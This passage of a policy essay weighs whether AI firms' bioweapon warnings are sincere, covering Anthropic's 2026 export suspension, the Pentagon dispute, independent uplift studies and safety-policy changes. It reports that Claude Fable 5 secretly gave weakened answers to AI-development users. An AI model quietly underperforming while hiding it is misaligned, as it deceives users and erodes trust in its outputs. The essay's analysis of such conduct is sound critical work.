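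The order could reach employees in the United States because of the same export rule that complicates weapons testing with foreign colleagues. The stated concern was "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. This wording comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and readers can learn little from it about what was wrong with these two models.

Press accounts of the underlying reason differ. RUSI describes a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, mentions broader fears of misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Anthropic said that the government had given it no clear reason (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The jailbreak account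 is plausible because the company explained its defenses against jailbreaks when it restored the models, but the letter's wording is too general to confirm it.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its customers' nationalities in time. On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

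Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Fable, Mythos and future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes part of that last promise as helping to develop standards.

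The suspension lasted about 19 days. Anthropic's revenue averaged roughly $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, which comes to $1.7 billion over 19 days. The company could have lost only part of that, because the order did not affect older Claude models and few customers had come to depend on the suspended model, which had been out for three days.

American competitors had little time to benefit. By the end of June, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". The longer-term winners may be foreign and open-weight developers. RUSI argues that the shutdown gives other countries a reason to build their own models or rely on open ones, because it showed that Washington can cut off allies overnight. Nobody can recall published weights. This is the main safety argument against them, but it also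 gives a hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Singapore a reason to prefer them. The national security order therefore strengthened the commercial case for the products that Anthropic supposedly wanted to suppress.

### One company's loss and the position of large companies

Anthropic's exclusion did little harm to large technology companies as a group. All but one of the eight companies that signed classified agreements in May were already big, the exception being the startup Reflection. Money that might have gone to Anthropic went to other suppliers. The exclusion is therefore consistent with the view that talk of danger enriches the industry's leaders collectively, but supporters of that view would still have to show that such talk brought in the business. The Pentagon chose those suppliers after they accepted its terms.

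Refusing the government's contract terms also became riskier for the same companies. Before 2026, a supplier that refused a term risked losing the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, it also risks an official finding that it endangers national security. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about discussing disputes with the Pentagon in public.

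This pressure probably hurts small companies more. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and do without military revenue, because businesses buy most of its product. A startup that earns half its income from the Pentagon could do neither, and would have to accept almost any lawful term. Government coercion could therefore give large companies an advantage over small ones, even though none of the large companies asked for it.

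### Refuted capture, failed capture or state control

These cases count against the broad claim that weapons warnings made Anthropic a protected insider, but they don't refute the capture theory as a whole. A company that controlled its regulators would be unlikely to lose its place in the military and then its newest product. Anthropic lost its military work even though, by February, it held a top-secret facility clearance that had taken 18 months of vetting.

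This argument is weaker against narrower claims, because the government is not a single actor. The Pentagon was acting as an angry customer, and neither it nor the Commerce Department writes California's safety laws. Agencies also disagreed about Anthropic. In April, within weeks of the ban, the NSA and NASA were reportedly using the first Mythos model. After a summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the Pentagon kept defending the company's exclusion in court. A company in that position might still influence some officials.

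The April reconciliation fits the critics' argument better than any other part of this history. Anthropic had described Mythos as dangerous, and agencies that had just received orders to drop the company wanted the model. But they may have wanted it because it was good at finding flaws in their own software, an ability that did not depend on how Anthropic described it.

The Pentagon dispute does not show that Anthropic tried to capture the government and failed. Anthropic wanted to limit what the government did with Anthropic's own product. Competitors were free to offer fewer limits and took the business, so Anthropic's position helped its rivals instead of raising their costs. Failed capture is a reasonable explanation in principle, because companies often lobby for favors and lose. But if favorable treatment shows capture and punishment shows failed capture, no event could count against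 the theory, so anyone who makes this argument needs separate evidence of an attempt.

Hegseth made a different accusation, that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Michael said its executives had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions to the two limits. There are good reasons to dislike a private company deciding how an elected government may fight. But a company that overreaches this way is trying to keep control of its technology, which doesn't protect it from competition.

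The events best fit a third explanation, that the state has been gaining control over the developers. Officials demanded unrestricted use from every AI contractor, threatened to compel the one that refused, and later decided which companies could have Mythos 5. They also obtained promises about models Anthropic had not yet built. RUSI sees the government as using economic coercion to reclaim control of frontier AI, with Anthropic as the public example.

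Companies' warnings about danger may have helped officials turn government power on them. Securitization requires someone to declare a threat. A company can do that, but only the state can use the exceptional measures that follow. In June, Amodei wrote in an essay that Mythos had revealed risks to critical infrastructure and national security. The export order followed soon after, on national security grounds. No public document shows that the essay influenced the order, and officials had been studying Mythos since April. Still, a company that publicly calls its product a security risk is in a weak position to object when the government agrees.

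State control is also far from complete. Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, won in one court, and had its models back within three weeks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. The full court could still narrow the government's power to impose that punishment.

State control and industry capture call for different remedies. If companies have too much influence, the remedy is more independent regulators. If officials have too much power over companies, courts and published rules matter more, and giving an agency more discretion would make the problem worse. The two problems can also develop together. Anthropic had to promise to work on standards for future models to get its products back, so the promise began as a concession. If those standards later become requirements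 that the largest developers helped write and smaller ones cannot meet, the promise will have given Anthropic an advantage it did not have before the government shut its models down.

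## Evidence on weapons risk from people without a stake

A company can profit as easily from a true warning as from a false one, so neither Anthropic's fights with the government nor its interest in regulation shows whether the weapons warning is true. In the boiler example, a landlord who distrusts the plumber can call an inspector who sells no boilers. If the inspector also finds a leak, the plumber's fee is no longer much reason to doubt the plumber about it. Several groups that sell no AI models have examined the weapons claim and support part of it.

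### Who counts as independent

Researchers can depend on AI developers for money, access or jobs. A developer can refuse to let a critic test an unreleased model, or one without safeguards. A tester may also hope to work for a developer later. Elizabeth Kelly went to work for one after running the US AI Safety Institute.

A tie to an AI developer could bias a study toward either alarm or reassurance. A developer that gains influence from its warnings might welcome frightening results, but one that wants to sell to hospitals and avoid lawsuits would prefer reassuring ones. A tie is therefore a reason to check a study's methods, but it does not show the direction of any bias. Researchers without such ties can also have a stake. A biosecurity group, for example, might raise less money for its research if biological threats looked small.

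### Concern outside the companies

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set an AI drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a University of Texas review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the model listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours, some known and some new. Urbina's team worked on medicines and had no chatbot to protect from competitors. But their model was not a chatbot, and someone would still have had to make the molecules.

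A classroom exercise at MIT came closer to what Amodei later told the Senate. Within an hour, chatbots had named candidate pandemic pathogens for the students and suggested ways to obtain them. A paper on the exercise appeared in June 2023, seven weeks before Amodei's testimony. It shows that people at a university came to a similar worry using chatbots, but not that outsiders had the idea first, because Anthropic had already been working with biosecurity experts for months. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

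In September 2026, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether talk of AI catastrophe was a ploy to raise the value of a stock market listing. Jetelina answered "I don't know" and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle (*What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity*, reprinted by Portside, 2026).

### The reassuring studies of 2024

The first controlled studies found little evidence that language models help people create biological threats or plan attacks. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, written tasks about creating biological threats. Some could use only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and that the improvement could have been due to chance. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found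 no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Only RAND's study is independent, because OpenAI was testing its own product, but their findings agree. Neither study included laboratory work. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

### Models against experts on written tests

By 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that come up in laboratories. The test's lead author works at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Chan and colleagues report that the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialties. It outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

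Both scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as they would at work. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

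The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern using questions that it wrote itself and kept private, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, biology experts scored 44 percent. The best models scored almost 90 percent higher, which implies a score of a little over 80 percent.

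AISI also tested people, asking non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. That is still a large effect, and AISI's statistical range for the odds ratio, from 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small one.

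In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and two universities gave novices up to 13 hours to solve computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background took written tests, and 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

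The multiple sounds more impressive than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Someone with 17 percent accuracy is not a competent virologist, although a patient attacker could keep trying.

### The trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked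 without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before they stopped.

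So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

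The result surprised people who had no commercial stake in it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Respondents predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the testing organization METR (2026), reports that several people then lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

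The outside experts had overestimated how much AI would help, so their agreement with a warning does not make it correct. But if independent specialists made that mistake in good faith, an AI company such as Anthropic could have too.

### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

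Biologists call this sort of skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. How much protection it gives is in dispute. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from SecureBio, separates manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from expert judgment, which can take years. The essay contends that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of high-school and university students acquire every year.

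The trial supports that view only in part. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, far more than the researchers expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even though half of the participants were from biological fields and all were given the equipment. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not test.

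Bad advice from the models explains some of the failures that might look like clumsiness. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reported on the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, participants first used a computer to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. This raises the success rate for the hands-on part to as much as 41 percent, from the 21 percent calculated using all 56.

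AISI's unpublished laboratory studies also look less reassuring than the Active Site trial. AISI reports that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the Active Site trial. But AISI has not reported success rates or how people without AI fared, and until it does, its finding deserves much less weight than the trial's.

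### How far newer models have moved

When the laboratory trial began, the leading models were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before it ended. By December 2026, all these models were more than a year old, and developers had released several newer generations.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger benefit. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from commercially made DNA. This is the most worrying claim in the recent literature, although giving accurate guidance is easier than getting a novice to follow it.

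Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step biology tasks done at a computer, and the leading agents match or exceed experts. In a laboratory check, one of OpenAI's 2025 models wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Few amateurs own such a robot, but a small organized group might be able to buy or rent one.

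Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might soon supply the missing expertise for a biological weapon looks roughly right on knowledge, since by 2025 models were outperforming specialists on practical questions that textbooks answer badly. The best trial of whether this lets an untrained person make something dangerous found little sign in 2025 that it does, but there is no follow-up with 2026 models. Independent science has so far neither confirmed nor refuted the warning.

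### How outside reviewers judge the evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the latest in a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. It had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it controlled the content. They concluded that models match or exceed human experts on many tests relevant to weapons, that evidence that models help in practice is mixed, and that the effect on risk is highly uncertain.

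Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to rely on the companies for some of its evidence. Its main example of substantial help, a study of tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, comes from Anthropic's own testing of Claude Opus 4. The report came out about two weeks before the Active Site results, so it could not take them into account. It explains that better evidence is scarce because a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaty banning biological weapons, and because governments classify much of the relevant data.

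Chan and colleagues, who work in a university pharmacology division, wrote seven months later and had seen the trial's results. They judge that AI gives real help, but mainly with digital work, and that carrying out the physical work remains a substantial barrier. They also warn against applying results for novices to everyone else. A trained biologist can ask better questions and spot bad answers, and a state program may gain little in relative terms but still do more harm with what it gains. The Active Site trial provides no evidence on either group.

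### Shared funders and shared staff

A skeptic can object that much of this "independent" research comes from people close to the companies. The Active Site trial is the clearest case. The Packard Foundation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorized publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations.

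The table applies the test of independence to the main sources.

| Source | Money | Access to models | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | University employer | None needed for a review | None apparent |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Commissioned by governments | None needed for a review | Uses some company evidence |
| AISI | British government | Needs developers' cooperation for unreleased models | Helps companies test their safeguards |
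| Hong and colleagues | Foundations and the developers' industry body | Models with safety filters off | Staff of six developers helped |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some authors employed by Scale AI | Models with safeguards on | Scale AI sells services to developers |
| OpenAI's 2024 study | OpenAI | Its own model | OpenAI's own staff |

AISI is more independent than most of the others, but not fully. Before December 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing for dangerous capabilities. RAND's center for AI and security takes philanthropic money. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but most research organizations would say the same, so the statement alone is weak evidence of independence.

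The groups also overlap. Jasper Götting of SecureBio is the lead author of the Virology Capabilities Test and a co-author of the Scale AI study. He also sat on the committee that decided which participants in the laboratory trial had attended enough sessions to be included in one of its analyses. Staff from SecureBio and RAND helped with that trial, and the two organizations later produced the reanalysis. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) lists organizations that do or fund this research, including universities, government institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and all the frontier developers. Five studies from such a small field are weaker evidence than five by unconnected researchers, because people who share colleagues can share assumptions.

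The overlap has not produced a uniform message, since much the same circle of people produced both the alarming test scores and the reassuring laboratory trial. This is a better defence than the usual one, that expertise is scarce, as it is among government testers, which only excuses the problem. If the developers paid for the trial to frighten the public, the result did not serve that purpose. They might have hoped for a reassuring result, but critics would then have to explain why companies that profit from fear wanted to reduce it.

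The trial's methods also limited how much a biased funder or researcher could influence the results. Active Site registered its main measure of success before the trial began, and its analysis plan before anyone knew which group had done better. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. These methods do not prevent bias in the choice of question. The funders were consulted on the design, and a trial of novices may miss the help AI gives trained people.

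Another trial, using current models and paid for by someone with no connection to the industry, would answer the objection most convincingly. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and recommends running one about every six months. The $1.9 million is nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget, but slightly less than the Pentagon initially committed to each of its four AI suppliers in 2025.

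## What the developers' conduct shows about sincerity

Independent research supports part of the weapons warning, but a company can give a true warning without believing it. Since outsiders can't see what Dario Amodei or Sam Altman believes, they can look for signs of sincerity in what the developers did, particularly when it cost them money.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a person's beliefs because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not hold them. A man who drives forty minutes out of his way every morning to avoid a bridge he calls unsafe probably means what he says, unless he has another reason to take the longer road, such as a business there. Calling the bridge unsafe would reveal little by itself.

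Even an admirable act by an AI company is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have been less likely to do the same. Much of what the developers did suggests that they feared hackers or runaway AI, but a company can fear both without worrying much about bioweapons.

### Warnings before there were products

Some founders warned about AI long before they had AI products to sell. Before OpenAI existed, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also ranked AI above an engineered virus in a 2011 interview, when his company was about a year old. Neither man suggested that AI would help someone make the virus.

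Legg also raised the subject in private. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Legg said he often brought up the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Warnings in job interviews might attract a certain kind of recruit, but they do little to advertise a company to customers.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they said. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven employees left to found the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its founders later became very rich, but they could not have counted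 on that in 2021.

An insincere founder would have had little reason to talk about human extinction in 2011 or 2015, when most of the field thought machines capable of causing it were many years away. But the warnings were never entirely separate from commercial interests. In June 2015 Altman told a conference audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records the remark and Altman's suggestion that the government spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and had just put money into a company working on AI safety.

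The early warnings are fairly good evidence that these founders thought AI was dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what the founders believed about bioweapons, or of what they believed ten years later, when many billions of dollars were involved.

### GPT-2

Critics who accuse the developers of hype often begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it published a version 8 percent of the size. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began calling this a "staged release" in May and released larger versions over the following months while selected research institutions studied the full model.

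*How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019) summarizes a report that OpenAI published with the third version of GPT-2, which was about half the size of the full model. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In November it released the full model's weights, partly to help people detect text written by GPT-2.

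Some people accused OpenAI of seeking publicity from the start. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses that accusation, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how well the model wrote. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing them up. Amodei's private briefings on biology raised the same problem four years later.

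The staged release of GPT-2 is weak evidence of sincerity because OpenAI gave up little by it. OpenAI had no product whose sales could suffer, and it got a great deal of press coverage, so a lab that wanted only attention might well have done the same. OpenAI's eventual release of the full model is stronger evidence, because a company using fear as an excuse to keep GPT-2 for itself would have stopped before the last stage. But the model was not worth much by then, and OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its far more valuable successor. It sold access to GPT-3 instead.

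### Safeguards that cost customers something

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse are more useful evidence of sincerity because they address the danger in question and the company pays for them every day. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required specific protections for models that reached specific capabilities. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

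Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Classifiers check users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of CBRN material. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so stealing something as large as a model's weights would take a long time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had begun preparing these measures while its previous model was still below the threshold.

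The classifiers inconvenienced users slightly by sometimes blocking legitimate questions, and running them required what Anthropic called "moderate" extra computing. Nine months later, the company described the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable". That makes it easier for other developers to copy the safeguards, but it also makes the safeguards weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted only a reputation for caution might have adopted them too.

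Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet, at an awkward time. On 14 May, about a week before it released Opus 4, it changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave the sensible explanation that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft.

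Still, a purely cynical company could have declared that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. The tests were ambiguous, so few outsiders could have contradicted that claim. Anthropic instead chose the more burdensome option.

Claude Fable 5 gives clearer evidence because its customers lost more. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones, and passed them to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, reported that a new classifier had cut these diversions by about 85 percent. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic therefore risked losing wealthy pharmaceutical customers to a competitor whose model would answer. This is the most direct evidence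 from any developer's conduct that it takes its own bioweapons warning seriously.

The sacrifice also benefited Anthropic. Blocking biology allowed it to sell Fable 5 to everyone else immediately, shortly after it had confidentially filed to offer shares to the public. Anthropic says it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. A company might also block biology because it fears lawsuits, but only if it thinks its model could contribute to an attack, or at least that a jury might think so.

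Another restriction on Fable 5 looks much worse. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the model gave deliberately weakened answers to people doing advanced AI development, without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers complained furiously, and within about a day of the launch the company apologized and promised to make the limits visible. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

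Ball had a point. The biology restriction was visible and mostly drove away Anthropic's own customers. The restriction on AI research was hidden and mostly hurt people building other models, while Anthropic could keep using its best model for its own research. Someone who sincerely feared runaway AI development might defend that policy, but so might someone who only wanted to stay ahead. The research restriction is no evidence that Anthropic was sincere about weapons, but it is fairly strong evidence that the company could use a safety argument in its own favor.

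### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, two months before Fable 5, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had no plans to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use Mythos to repair important software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

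The danger was real. Mythos had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work for Anthropic, titled his post on the project's first day *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

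How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. The credits were worth little more than a day of its revenue and presumably cost it less than their list price. The bigger cost was the lost sales during the nine weeks before Fable 5 brought similar technology to the public. Nobody outside the company knows how large those losses were, or whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

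In return, Anthropic got worldwide publicity and gave some of the world's richest potential customers access to its best model, which they would pay for once their credits ran out. An insincere company with the same model would also have had reasons to restrict it, because a wave of attacks made with Mythos would have been ruinous. The restriction is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders feared what Mythos could do to software, but it provides little evidence about their views on pathogens.

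### Racing, and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has kept building more capable models while warning about their dangers. Many people find this hard to reconcile, since someone who expects a technology to cause a catastrophe would presumably stop making it. The company replies that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will lead the technology's development.

That reply is convenient, but it is more convincing for weapons than for some other dangers. If Anthropic keeps a model on its own servers and blocks questions about making viruses, it can sell the model without giving terrorists much help. Nobody has a comparably simple safeguard against an AI system escaping human control. Racing therefore conflicts more with Anthropic's warnings about losing control of AI than with its warnings about bioweapons.

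Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

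Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons the same day. Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed the dangerous thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Washington had turned against regulation. A company might also be unable to meet the highest security standards on its own. RAND had judged protection against the most capable government hackers "currently not possible".

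Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless company, which is when the commercial pressure to release is greatest. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains commitments that depend on competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has taken back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models.

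The change affected weapons safeguards unevenly. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the protections that stop people with basic technical training from making known chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt defenses against expert teams trying to make something far worse than COVID-19, strong enough that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat them. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers. It has therefore promised less than it thinks the worst biological weapons require, though it deserves some credit for publishing its own plan alongside that recommendation.

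A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the time comes to pause. An insincere company would have made the promise in 2023, benefited from the reputation it brought, and dropped it as that time approached. That is roughly what happened, so the change counts against sincerity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute interpreted the change that way, describing the company's earlier stance as a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

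A sincere company might have made the same change if it came to believe that pausing alone would do more harm than good. Anthropic also says it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but chose not to. Outsiders cannot verify its motive, but a quiet redefinition would have attracted less criticism than a public retreat.

### Weak safety frameworks elsewhere

Other companies' written commitments were mostly weaker than Anthropic's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible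 standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. However, the study assessed documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The study also predates Anthropic's retreat in February 2026.

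The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The grades are alarming, but they don't show much hypocrisy, because xAI and Mistral had said little in public about CBRN weapons. Weak safeguards are evidence of insincerity only at companies that warned about these weapons, and those companies scored better.

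### Whether danger is advertising

The simplest cynical explanation is that companies call their models dangerous to persuade customers and investors that the models are powerful, and to look responsible as well.

A warning about a model's hacking ability is partly an advertisement, because a model that can break into software can also find the flaws before criminals do, and banks will pay for that. Anthropic's warning about Mythos was also very good publicity for the model, whether or not the company intended it to be.

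Warnings about biological weapons make poorer advertising. A bank has no use for a model's knowledge of how to recover a virus. It might take that knowledge as a sign of general ability, but it could learn the same thing from ordinary benchmarks. Warnings about pathogens also tend to bring blocked questions and attention from regulators, neither of which makes software more attractive. xAI has not sold its chatbot this way, as it presumably would have if such warnings were a cheap and reliable way to attract customers.

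Investors are more plausible targets of such warnings than customers. Someone who believes that a technology could end the world may also believe that it could earn trillions. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

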